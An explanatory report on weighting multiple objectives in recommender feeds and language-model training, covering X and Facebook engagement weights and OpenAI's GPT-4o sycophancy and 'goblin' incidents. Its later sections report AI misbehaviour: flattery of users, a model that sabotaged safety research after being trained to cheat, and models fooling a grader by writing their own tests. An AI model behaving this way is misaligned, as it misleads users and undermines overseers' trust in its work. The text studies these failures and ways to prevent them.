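Each new set of weights normally requires a new training run. Ramé, Couairon and colleagues (2023), in *Rewarded soups*, avoid this by training once per reward and choosing the balance later. They make a copy of the same starting model for each reward, train each copy on its own reward, and average the copies' parameters:

blended parameters = λ · (parameters of copy 1) + (1 − λ) · (parameters of copy 2).

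With blending, testing eleven balances between two rewards takes two training runs instead of eleven, plus an evaluation of each blend. In tests on text, images and simulated movement, Ramé, Couairon and colleagues found that the blends offered trade-offs close to those of models trained directly on weighted sums of the rewards. Like an averaged reward model, a blend takes no more compute to run than a single copy, and it works only because the copies share a starting model.

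However, the share λ is distinct from the weight on a reward. In a model with one parameter, the first reward might be highest at 0 and the second at 1. If both fall off equally fast on either side, the best setting for an equally weighted sum is 0.5, the average of the two copies. If the second reward falls off four times as fast, the best setting is 0.8, but an equal blend still gives 0.5. With many parameters, a blend can also miss the best trade-offs altogether.

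Someone still has to choose λ, using the same metrics, judges or live tests as before, though trying another value takes little compute. Training the copies separately adds a risk, because nothing restrains each copy from exploiting its reward. A copy trained only on brevity might learn to give empty answers, and blending it with a copy that solves problems at length may not produce a model that solves them briefly.

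## Weighted engagement predictions in social media feeds

A social media feed also ranks options by a weighted sum, with predictions of what a person will do in place of rewards. On X, formerly Twitter, models estimate how likely the person opening the app is to like each candidate post, reply to it, report it and so on. The system multiplies each probability by a weight, adds the results and sorts the posts by the total:

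combined objective = w₁ · P(like) + w₂ · P(reply) + … + wₙ · P(report).

Twitter published the weights for its engagement predictions in 2023. *Engagement Weight Calculator* lists 0.5 for a like and 13.5 for a reply, and Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists −369 for a report. The table applies these weights to two posts.

| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Chance of a report | Score |
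|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 0.5% | 0 | 0.12 |
| B | 2% | 3% | 0 | 0.42 |
| B, with a small chance of a report | 2% | 3% | 0.1% | 0.05 |

Post A is five times as likely as post B to get a like, but B ranks first because a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. A one-in-a-thousand chance that this viewer will report B is enough to rank it below A.

The weighted sum is the average number of points that showing the post would earn. If each weight were what the action is worth to the viewer, the sum would be the expected value of showing the post. This holds even if the same people tend to like and reply, because averages of related actions still add up. But the formula gives a reply the same worth with or without a like, and a reply without a like may well be the start of an argument.

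### From a prediction to a satisfied user

When the target is users' lasting satisfaction, a high score is a sign of it only if people do what the models predict, they do so because they value the post, and individually good posts make a good feed over months.

Large weights on rare actions make the score sensitive to small prediction errors. If the true chance of a report on B is 0.05% instead of 0.1%, B's score should be 0.23, which is higher than A's. Among 2,000 viewers, that is the difference between one report and two. JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5* (2026), a blogger's account of X's code, says the system picks 35 posts from a few thousand candidates, so the optimiser's curse also applies.

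A reply earns 13.5 points whether it thanks the author or insults them. If people reply to posts they dislike, more accurate predictions don't help, because the model also gets better at finding posts that start arguments.

The sum also scores each post as if the viewer saw nothing else, so twenty posts about the same scandal could each score highly and together make a tedious feed. X corrects for some of this after adding up the points. For example, JOPR reports that X multiplies the score of an author's second post by 0.625 and that of the third by about 0.44. No multiplier of this kind can account for slower effects, such as users tiring of the app or authors learning what gets replies.

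### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

Facebook's feed has the best-documented history of such weights because a former employee, Frances Haugen, disclosed internal documents in 2021. When users began to like, comment and reshare less in late 2017, Facebook responded by building its ranking around a new metric, "meaningful social interactions" (MSI), which gave points to each kind of interaction (Metz, *Likes, anger emojis and RSVPs*, 2021).

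| Interaction | Points in early 2018 |
|---|---|
| Like | 1 |
| Emoji reaction, or reshare without text | 5 |
| Reply to an event invitation | 15 |
| "Significant" comment, message or reshare | 30 |

A comment was significant if it contained at least five different tokens. The Wall Street Journal's version of the list, as *What the Facebook Papers Taught Us About Affect and Design* quotes it, gives 5 points for a reply to an invitation and 30 for an RSVP, but otherwise matches. Facebook could then multiply the total by a figure for closeness, such as 0.5 for members of the same group and 0.3 for strangers. A significant comment worth 30 points could therefore earn 9 if it came from a stranger, whether its five words were insulting or kind.

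The staff who set these weights asked in an internal note how to do it rigorously "in a little over one month". They surveyed more than 69,000 people in five countries about what feedback they found meaningful to give and receive. They also ran experiments that gave some posts a few more likes and others a few more comments, and used the results to predict how many more posts people would write after getting each kind of feedback. A weight fitted this way partly measures how well an interaction keeps authors posting, which can differ from its value to readers.

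Facebook told Metz that a "significant amount" of research went into MSI and that it ran three tests on a subset of users before the launch. By the company's own measures, social interactions, daily users, revenue and time spent on the feed all rose during 2018. But in April 2018 staff found that MSI was reducing the number of daily Android users in India, and by early 2019 the ranking team had concluded that optimising for it no longer increased the number of sessions.

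Staff also found problems that these metrics didn't show. An analysis in November 2018 found that posts linking to BuzzFeed got more clicks when they had more negative comments, and the same was true of 13 other popular publishers and domains. Staff warned in the memo that the financial incentives Facebook had created did "not appear to be aligned with our mission".

### The price of an angry reaction

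Facebook gave emoji reactions extra weight before it adopted the Meaningful Social Interactions (MSI) metric. According to The Washington Post's *Five points for anger, one for a ‘like’* (2021), it had counted each reaction as five likes since 2017 because it believed that posts which draw many reactions keep people more engaged. One employee asked whether this would fill the feed with controversial posts. Nieman Lab (2021) reports that the company's data scientists confirmed in 2019 that posts which drew angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity and low-quality news.

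Facebook cut the angry reaction's weight to 1.5 points and then to zero, in a change planned for about October 1, 2020. To choose the final value, staff consulted the communications department about whether 0 or 0.5 would be "more externally defendable", according to a July 2020 proposal quoted by Metz.

After the change, company data scientists found that users saw less misinformation, less disturbing content and less graphic violence, while their activity on Facebook stayed the same. If that is right, the old weight had not increased activity. But Facebook planned several other changes for the same date, including new weights for the other reactions and a filter for deleted and one-character comments, and these may explain some of the improvement.

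The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, objected to the Post's account because every emoji reaction had the same weight, and people used "love" 25 to 30 times as often as "angry", so love had far more influence on the feed. This fairly corrects the idea that Facebook singled out anger for a bonus. But the feed ranks individual posts, and 100 angry reactions still raised a post's score as much as 500 likes.

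Facebook also tried to demote harmful posts directly by halving their scores. This pushed most of them far down the feed. But a few posts had scores as high as a billion, and half a billion still ranked first. The penalty failed on exactly the posts with the widest reach, as we would expect when scores have a heavy tail. A cap on the score, or a fixed low rank for demoted posts, would have avoided this.

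In reply to these reports, the company said it continued "to work to understand what content creates negative experiences" and to reduce the distribution of such content, including content that draws a disproportionate number of angry reactions.

### Which of X's weights are public

The 2023 release first let outsiders see Twitter's weights, though Messing, in *What can we learn from Twitter's open source algorithm*, called the published code "highly redacted" and incomplete. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us* noted that the file had already changed once since the release and would be useful only if Twitter kept it current. Elon Musk, Twitter's owner, had pledged to keep it current, but Social Media Today reports that the company didn't.

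X published new code three times in 2026.

- On January 20 it released the code for a new system, and Musk promised updates every four weeks, according to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026). Tech Labari's *What You Need To Know About X’s New Algorithm* notes that the company kept the specific numbers to itself.
- On May 15 it added a version of the ranking pipeline that outsiders can run, as the notes to xAI's *X For You Feed Algorithm* (2026) explain. The numerical weights were still missing, according to *X just open-sourced its algorithm again. This time it's one model*.
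- In mid-August it published the weights, along with its filters and model configuration. A TechCrunch report, quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* (2026), puts the new codebase at 10 to 15 times the size of the old one.

JOPR's account gives these values for August, and Social Media Today, relaying Business Insider, gives matching figures for replies and copied links.

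| Action | 2023 | August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 13.5 | 5 |
| Reply to an original post by someone the viewer follows and who follows back | 13.5 | 20 |
| Copying the post's link | – | 20 |
| Report | −369 | −234 |

With the August weights and no mutual follow, post A scores 0.08 and post B scores 0.16. A 0.1% chance of a report lowers B's score to −0.07. The new system maps all negative scores to a narrow range just above zero, so those posts keep their order but rank below every other post. If the viewer and the author of B follow each other, B scores 0.61, or 0.38 with the same chance of a report.

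JOPR explains that the weights multiply the predicted probabilities for one viewer, so the formula subtracts nothing for reports that other people have already made. A 0.1% chance that the viewer will report a post therefore offsets a 47% chance of a like. Readers soon divided 234 by 0.5 and wrongly concluded that one report cancels 468 likes.

The weights also don't measure how much X values each action. According to JOPR, the code gives frequency as one reason for their size, since a rare action needs a large multiplier to affect the ranking. Normalising rewards is meant to solve this same problem of units, which X handles by setting the weights manually. Copying a link has 40 times the weight of liking a post, but that may mostly reflect how seldom people copy links.

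Outsiders can't confirm that X uses the published numbers in the feed people see. X can also change them at any time, as it evidently did between 2023 and 2026.

### Whether people value what they engage with

Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025), in *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, tested the link between engagement and value on Twitter. In February 2023 they recruited 806 users in the United States. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets from each user's ranked feed, and the researchers added the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. The users then answered questions about all the tweets, shown in random order, including whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

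The table shows how the ranked feed differed from the chronological one, in standard deviations.

| Measure | Difference |
|---|---|
| Anger that the author expresses | +0.47 |
| Hostility towards the reader's or the other political side | +0.24 |
| Anger that the reader feels | +0.27 |
| Happiness that the reader feels | +0.12 |
| Reader wants such tweets, all topics | +0.06 |
| Reader wants such tweets, political ones only | −0.18 |

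Twitter's A/B tests had shown that people spend more time on the platform with the ranked feed. When asked, however, users valued its tweets only slightly more than tweets picked for being recent, and they valued its political tweets less. If we use their answers as a proxy for the target, the political tweets are a case of drift in a deployed system.

Both feeds depend on the accounts a user follows, and the chronological feed shows what those choices produce without ranking. The extra anger in the ranked feed therefore can't come only from users following angry people. But the study took a snapshot of each feed, and users who said they didn't want a tweet may have been giving the answer that sounded better.

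In *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) surveyed 715 Americans who used X in September and October 2024. They asked participants how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as tradition, caring and hedonism, and used a language model to label the values that posts expressed. They compared the two orderings of the values with a rank correlation, which is 1 if they match, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other.

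| Posts compared with the user's own values | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| From accounts they follow | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Favored by the ranking | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Liked by the user | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Reposted by the user | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Replied to by the user | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People followed accounts that shared their values, but from those accounts the ranking favored posts that expressed other values. A second study by the same team again found a negative figure for Democrats (−0.20) and a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.04).

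Epstein and colleagues suggest that replies are responsible. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but under the 2023 weights they would have accounted for between half and two-thirds of all the points. Users who argue with posts they dislike would then see more such posts and argue more.

The evidence for this loop is much thinner than the evidence for the mismatch. The engagement data with value labels consist of 961 actions by 149 people. If replies were 6.8% of those, the figures in the last row are based on about 65 replies. The weights X used in late 2024 aren't public. Epstein and colleagues say the mechanism still needs a causal test with more data. A summary from their sponsor, Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), goes further than the paper by saying that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with, even though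 likes and reposts matched people's values quite well.

X's former head of product, Nikita Bier, partly confirmed the explanation. 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026) reports that he called the reply predictor the largest contributor to "ragebait", posts written to make people angry. He said that X boosted it 15-fold for friends' posts in July 2026, and that this reduced ragebait by an order of magnitude. Boosting friends' posts ranks other people's posts lower, since only the order matters. The published code seems to show a fourfold increase rather than a 15-fold one, because it adds 15 to a weight of 5. X hasn't published data on the result.

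### Effects on opinions and on authors

Both audits describe feeds at one point in time. Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) summarises a field experiment, published in *Nature*, that randomly assigned nearly 5,000 American users to the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. People who switched to the ranked feed engaged more, and their opinions became more conservative on several issues, including the war in Ukraine. People who switched away from it showed no comparable change.

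This asymmetry matters to anyone who evaluates a feed by turning the ranking off for some users. Such a test could miss an effect on opinions that had already happened and persisted. Milli and colleagues mention an earlier study of Facebook and Instagram that found no significant effect on political polarisation over periods of up to three months. The platforms and outcomes differ, so the results don't necessarily conflict.

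Experiments on individual users also don't measure changes in what other people write. In 2018 BuzzFeed's Jonah Peretti complained to Facebook about a post titled "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying". The Wall Street Journal (2021) reports that the post received 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race, while BuzzFeed's news videos and articles on animals did poorly. If all those comments had counted as significant, they would have earned as many points as 480,000 likes, before any multiplier for closeness. Peretti blamed MSI. He had an interest in the complaint because BuzzFeed depended on Facebook for readers, but Facebook's own analysis of comments and clicks is consistent with it.

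Several European political parties also told Facebook that they had turned to negative posts because engagement with positive posts and policy posts had collapsed, according to an internal note from April 2019 that Metz describes. One Polish party's social media team estimated that its posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative. These are the parties' own accounts, and it is easier for them to blame Facebook than to take responsibility for negative campaigning. Still, the shift they describe is what Manheim and Garrabrant's adversarial failure would look like.

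An ordinary A/B test would show little of this. Users with the old weights and users with the new ones read posts by the same authors, who respond to the average of the two sets of weights. If those authors write more negative posts, both groups see them, so the difference between the groups stays small.

Publishing weights may help authors adapt their posts to a feed faster. The Knight First Amendment Institute raised this risk in 2023, and in August 2026 Business Insider used X's weights to work out what people should and shouldn't post. Such advice tends to treat the weights as points for each action a post receives, when they apply to predicted actions. It could still work indirectly if posts that ask readers to copy their links get copied more and the model learns to predict this. But the BuzzFeed post and the Polish campaign both came before Facebook's weights were public, so authors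 can evidently learn what ranks well in a feed from their own engagement numbers.

### Adding what users say they want

A platform can ask a sample of users whether they want to see more posts like a given one, train a model to predict the answer, and add that prediction to the sum. Suppose the viewer in the first example has a 60% chance of answering yes for post A and a 20% chance for post B. With the 2023 weights and no risk of a report, A ranks above B once the weight on the survey prediction exceeds 0.74.

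Milli and colleagues tried an extreme version, in which the survey answer was the only component. From the roughly 20 tweets each user had rated, they picked the ten the user most wanted. This feed was less angry, partisan and hostile than Twitter's. Most of the change came from removing tweets by the other political side and attacks on the user's own side. Attacks on the other side remained about as common.

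Users may want a feed that matches their views, in which case a survey-based ranking serves one part of the target at the expense of another. The small pool of tweets may also explain the result, since it probably contained few civil posts from political opponents. When Milli and colleagues broke ties in favor of less hostile tweets, they greatly reduced hostility towards the other side without showing people more tweets from their own side.

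There is some evidence that people are better off with recommendations based on what they think they should want. *Tailoring recommendation algorithms to ideal preferences makes users better off* compared these with recommendations based on what people actually wanted. People were more likely to click on the latter and enjoyed them more, but they felt their time was less well spent and were less willing to pay for the service or use it again. An engagement formula would count the clicks but none of these other responses.

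Companies that depend on advertising care most about whether people keep using their platforms. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024), which draws on the experience of several platforms, reports that more than one had found a survey prediction that correlated with long-term retention. Some of their other surveys showed no such correlation, and the result depended on the wording and on how the platform measured retention. The paper identifies no clear public evidence on this point, so outsiders have to rely on the platforms' own accounts.

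In practice, users answer few surveys but produce engagement data every time they scroll, so predictions of survey answers are noisier than predictions of likes. The earlier formula for unequal errors would therefore give survey predictions less weight. This doesn't justify letting engagement dominate, because the formula assumes that errors average out, and angry replies skew the result in the same direction no matter how many a platform collects.

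Asking users about single posts can't show how they judge a feed as a whole. The young adults in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) did judge their feeds as a whole, for instance by how well the posts balanced different perspectives. In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), users chose which values their feed should promote, and the resulting order of posts was uncorrelated with the engagement ranking. The lack of correlation shows that the two feeds differ, but not whether users would like the new one.

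Some platforms ask about whole sessions instead. YouTube has asked people whether they saw too many "clickbait" videos on their homepage that day. The answers don't show which video to move down, so a platform can't easily add them to the sum as another component. It could use them to compare two sets of weights in an A/B test.

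## Adding or replacing a component in a running system

Developers rarely leave a combined objective unchanged for long. A social media company might retrain its reply predictor, or a chatbot developer might add a reward based on new feedback. The old weights may then be wrong, even if the change itself is an improvement.

In the earlier example with unequal errors, the best weights on qualities A and B were 4 and 1, because the second model, which measured B, was much noisier than the first. Suppose engineers improve the second model until it is as accurate as the first. The table gives the average target value of the highest-scoring of 100 options.

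| Second model | Weights on A and B | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 4 and 1 | 2.5 |
| Improved | 4 and 1 | 2.7 |
| Improved | 1 and 1 | 3.2 |

With the old weights, the system gets only about a third of the available gain. A team that tested the new model without retuning might well decide it wasn't worth deploying.

Improving a model can even lower the target value. Suppose both models are equally accurate from the start, but the second model's scores are all four times too large. Tuning again gives weights of 4 and 1, which cancel the error in scale, and the winner's target value averages 3.2. If engineers then correct the scale but keep the weights, the average falls to 2.7.

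Weights can also become outdated when only the prompts change. *Outside the Purview of the Reward* (2026) uses a reward for following instructions in Indian languages. The reward is the share of instructions satisfied, plus 0.3 times the share of words in the right script, minus 0.3 times a score for repetition. The weight of the script relative to a single instruction therefore depends on how many instructions the prompt contains. Breaking one of two instructions lowers the reward by 0.5, more than the 0.3 lost by writing entirely in the wrong script, but breaking one of five lowers it by only 0.2.

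### Entangled components

In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) call this kind of dependence "entanglement" and count it among the main reasons such systems are expensive to maintain. They sum it up as "Changing Anything Changes Everything". The paper draws on experience at Google and contains no experiments, but simple arithmetic supports several of its warnings.

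A more accurate component can make the whole system less accurate if its errors resemble those of the other components. Suppose two models estimate the same quantity with independent errors, whose variances are 1 and 2. The best weighted average has an error variance of 0.67. Engineers then replace the second model with one whose error variance is 1, but which shares a pretrained starting point with the first, so that their errors have a correlation of 0.6. The best weighted average now has an error variance of 0.80. Retuning the weights can't recover the loss, because the correlation raises the error variance more than the new model's accuracy lowers it.

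Sculley and colleagues also describe correction cascades, in which engineers train one model to correct another's output, then perhaps a third to correct the second's. Each correction depends on the faults of the model below it. A hand-set length penalty can create the same dependence. If a reward model gives 0.01 undeserved points per token, a penalty of 0.01 per token cancels the bias. Once a new reward model removes the bias, a 300-token answer scores 2 points less than an equally good 100-token one. Removing the penalty first would have made answers too long, so changing either part alone makes the system worse, which Sculley and colleagues call an improvement deadlock.

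Fixed thresholds have the same problem. A retrained safety model, for example, could put different responses below Llama 2's threshold of 0.15. Sculley and colleagues suggest learning thresholds from held-out data, and keeping a frozen copy of an old component until engineers have fully checked its replacement. But other teams may be using a model's output without having told its developers, so engineers may not know about every system they need to check.

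Replacing the main model can make the settings around it obsolete too. Anthropic says it tunes Claude Code, its programming tool, before each release because each model behaves slightly differently. Claude Opus 4.7 tended to write at length, so in 2026 the company changed the tool's system prompt to make it briefer. InfoQ (2026) reports that, according to the company's diagnosis, this limit on verbosity lowered quality. Willison (2026) attributes the complaints from this period to three separate faults in the software around the model, not to the models themselves. The instruction had much the same effect as an overly strong length penalty, although a prompt has no numerical weight. One user's successful workaround, which InfoQ takes as confirmation of the diagnosis, is weak evidence because it countered five different failures at once.

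### GPT-4o and the thumbs-up reward

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT and made it sycophantic. The chatbot flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) says the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

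The rollout began on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded that the model was misbehaving and that night changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's developers often test many small adjustments independently and then combine them. Changes that look harmless individually can do damage together. In a made-up example, the primary reward scores a candid answer 1 point above a flattering one, and three new rewards each score the flattering answer 0.4 points above the candid one. The last column shows how the optimal policy under a KL penalty with β = 0.1 changes the odds of giving the candid answer instead of the flattering one.

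| New rewards added | Candid answer's lead | Odds multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.0 | 22,000 |
| One | 0.6 | 400 |
| Two | 0.2 | 7.4 |
| Three | −0.2 | 0.14 |

With any one of the new rewards added alone, the candid answer still scores far above the flattering one, so all three would pass if tested separately. A new reward can also dilute the primary one without favoring flattery, because even an unrelated reward weakens the primary reward's correlation with the advantage.

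We don't know that this is what happened to GPT-4o. OpenAI states as fact that it added the new reward, that its offline evaluations generally looked good, that the small group of users in an A/B test seemed to like the model, and that none of its deployment evaluations tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the positive results from users, and later called the launch the wrong decision.

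OpenAI's explanation of the cause is more tentative. Its "early assessment" is that the changes, which had each looked beneficial individually, may have contributed to the sycophancy in combination. It believes that together they weakened the primary reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI says only that it focused too much on short-term feedback. Neither account gives the reward weights or compares the model with one trained without the thumbs reward, so outsiders can't tell how much that reward contributed.

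The A/B test was also poorly suited to catching this fault. Its metrics included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data the new reward came from. If flattery earns more thumbs-up ratings, a flattering model will do well in both training and the test. The testers' impressions were at least partly independent of the ratings, which was a good reason to give them more weight.

Lambert (2025), in *Sycophancy and the art of the model*, suggests that OpenAI trained a separate reward model to predict the ratings, and that this model was too easy to exploit. He writes that reinforcement learning with several rewards "will always hillclimb on the simplest one". The experiments by Li and colleagues support the general idea but not the "always", since one of their Llama models kept much of its accuracy when they added a reward for brevity. Lambert's criticism that OpenAI made its training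 more complex faster than it expanded its evaluations seems stronger. Thumbs ratings always come from the person who wrote the prompt, and Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-author of *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, who thinks that sycophancy probably arises when this is the case.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its deployment process, to let personality or reliability problems block a launch even when A/B tests look good, and to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned an optional early-testing phase for some releases. Most of these changes are meant to catch faults before launch. OpenAI also wrote in its first account that it was revising its use of feedback to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem* (2025) that the company never says it will stop using binary user feedback as a reward.

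### Tracing the goblins to one reward

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a case with better evidence about the cause. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose 175% and "gremlin" rose 52%, as the model used more metaphors about creatures. The pattern became more obvious with GPT-5.4, and staff began looking for its source.

Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included a request for playful language. This personality accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of "goblin" mentions, about 78 times as many per response as in the rest of ChatGPT. The prompt could explain some of this, but not why the mentions kept becoming more frequent from one model to the next.

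Staff therefore examined outputs that the model had produced during reinforcement learning. For each task, they compared how each reward had scored outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" and outputs that didn't. The reward for the Nerdy personality stood out because it scored the creature outputs higher in 76.2% of the datasets. If staff had compared outputs from different tasks, a reward could have appeared to favor goblins only because they turn up more often in tasks where scores are high anyway.

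The 76.2% is a share of datasets, so it doesn't show how large the advantage was. If there were no real preference, we would expect around half. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of the surrounding text, since outputs with goblins may have been more playful throughout. Replacing "goblin" with an ordinary word and scoring the same text again would show how much of the reward came from the word itself.

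A more direct test is to train again without the suspected reward. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes four training runs with the same data, number of steps and random seed, which differ only in their rewards. One run uses random rewards, to show what training does without any useful signal. This isolates each reward's effect, but it would be very expensive for a model the size of GPT-5. The paper also reports an attempt to exploit the draft reward before training, which revealed three flaws, including full marks for a fluent answer that involved no computation.

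Some habits can't be traced to a reward. In *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026), a model already scored high for sycophancy after supervised training, before preference training began. Discouraging sycophancy during preference training left it at about the same level, and discouraging it more strongly began to reduce accuracy on other tests.

### How a trait grows without a reward of its own

Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give a formula for how a habit spreads through a policy's outputs. Let s measure the trait in a response, for example 1 if it mentions a goblin and 0 if it doesn't. Let ω be the response's probability after a training update divided by its probability before. Then

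change in the average of s = covariance of ω and s.

This is a form of the Price equation from evolutionary biology. Suppose 10% of responses mention goblins, and an update multiplies the probability of these responses by 1.09 on average and the probability of all others by 0.99. The share that mentions goblins rises to 10.9%, an increase equal to the covariance, 0.009. The formula gives the same result whether the reward favors goblins or something that tends to occur with them. It requires probabilities from the updated model, so it can only describe a change that has already happened.

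Soubki and colleagues tested it on a model with 0.5 billion parameters, which answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions that came with a suggested answer. The reward depended only on correctness. When the suggestions were right at least half the time during training, the model followed almost every wrong suggestion in the evaluation. With four options, a suggestion that is right half the time is right twice as often as a random guess, so a model that is weak at arithmetic can earn more reward by following it. Larger models may rely on suggestions less. But the experiment shows that a reward for correctness can produce sycophancy, so a developer shouldn't assume that such a reward will limit it.

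### Why the habit outlived the personality

OpenAI applied the Nerdy reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but during training, creature mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in samples without the prompt. The same parameters produce both kinds of response, so an update made under one prompt can change what the model writes under another.

The habit could also spread through reused outputs, because developers often train a model on text that an earlier model wrote. OpenAI found many examples containing "goblin" and "gremlin" in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5. It also found other overused creature words, including "raccoon", "troll", "ogre" and "pigeon".

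OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and mentions of creatures in GPT-5.4 Thinking dropped. It also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of the training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before staff found the cause, and it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did, even though it never had a Nerdy personality. OpenAI added an instruction to Codex, its programming tool, not to mention such creatures unless clearly relevant. The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious* quotes the instruction, which also covers "other animals". The instruction discourages the output but doesn't remove the learned habit from the model.

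In *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied when a habit spreads in this way. They trained two small models on responses that always included "Goblin", using a different system prompt for each run. When they trained under a playful mentor prompt, the habit stayed mostly confined to that prompt, where the share of responses with goblins was 62 percentage points higher than under others. Training under "You are a helpful assistant" made it spread widely. In general, habits spread further when the training prompt put the model in an internal state close to its default one.

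The gap also fell, from an average of 63.5 points to 4.8, when the models first learned the goblin habit with no system prompt and then trained on it again under other prompts. This might explain OpenAI's case if the reused outputs entered the training data without their Nerdy prompt, since they would then have taught the habit as default behavior. OpenAI doesn't say whether the prompt was left out, and the comparison is inexact because Zhao and colleagues taught the habit by example instead of rewarding it.

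Rewarding one behavior can also change a model's behavior in unrelated areas. According to Anthropic's *persona selection model*, training Claude to cheat on programming tasks also led it to sabotage safety research and express a desire for world domination. The company proposes that the model infers what sort of character would cheat and takes on that character's other traits.

### Dilution and spread need different fixes

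If OpenAI's assessment of GPT-4o is right, the new reward and the primary one acted on the same responses, and the balance between them was wrong. In that case, changing the weights or adding a gate to protect the primary reward could have fixed it. In the goblin case, the fault appeared in conversations where the Nerdy reward was never active. Lowering that reward's weight might have slowed the spread of creature words, but no other component discouraged them in ordinary conversations.

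The two faults also show up in different places. When one reward dilutes another, the primary reward's average should fall, or rise more slowly than before, while the combined objective rises. A developer who plots each component separately may see this. When a habit spreads, every component may look normal, because none of them measures the habit outside its intended setting. To find it, a developer has to compare outputs with and without the prompt and know what to look for. *The Goblins Are the Paperclips* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that a single odd noun is unusually easy to search for, and argues that less visible cases are probably much more common. The claim about frequency is speculation, but a shift in tone or confidence would be harder to notice.

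Rolling back to the previous model fixed GPT-4o within a day or so, because that version predated the update. Removing one reward wasn't enough to fix the goblin references, because they had built up across several models and their training data.

Zhao and colleagues tested a penalty meant to keep a trained habit from spreading to other prompts. It resembles the usual KL penalty, but it measures the model's distance from its starting point under the default prompt instead of the prompt used to train the task. In the supervised goblin runs under "You are a helpful assistant", a version of this penalty cut goblin mentions under other prompts from 39% to 4.5% with Qwen3-4B, and from 51% to 6% with Llama-3.1-8B. The habit remained under the training prompt.

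They also tried it in reinforcement learning on programming problems, where a model could fool the grader by writing its own test. The table shows results under the training prompt.

| Training | Correct solutions | Fooled the grader with a wrong solution |
|---|---|---|
| None | 38.0% | 0% |
| GRPO | 45.4% | 49.8% |
| GRPO with the usual KL penalty | 40.7% | 0% |
| GRPO with the penalty on default behavior | 44.2% | 0.2% |

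Both penalties almost eliminated cheating, but the penalty on default behavior seems to have kept more of the gain in accuracy. The 3.5-point difference is smaller than that method's standard deviation of 3.8, so confirming it would take more runs. This penalty can preserve only what the starting model already does. If supervised training has already filled a model's ordinary answers with mentions of goblins, as may have happened with GPT-5.5, the penalty would help keep them there.
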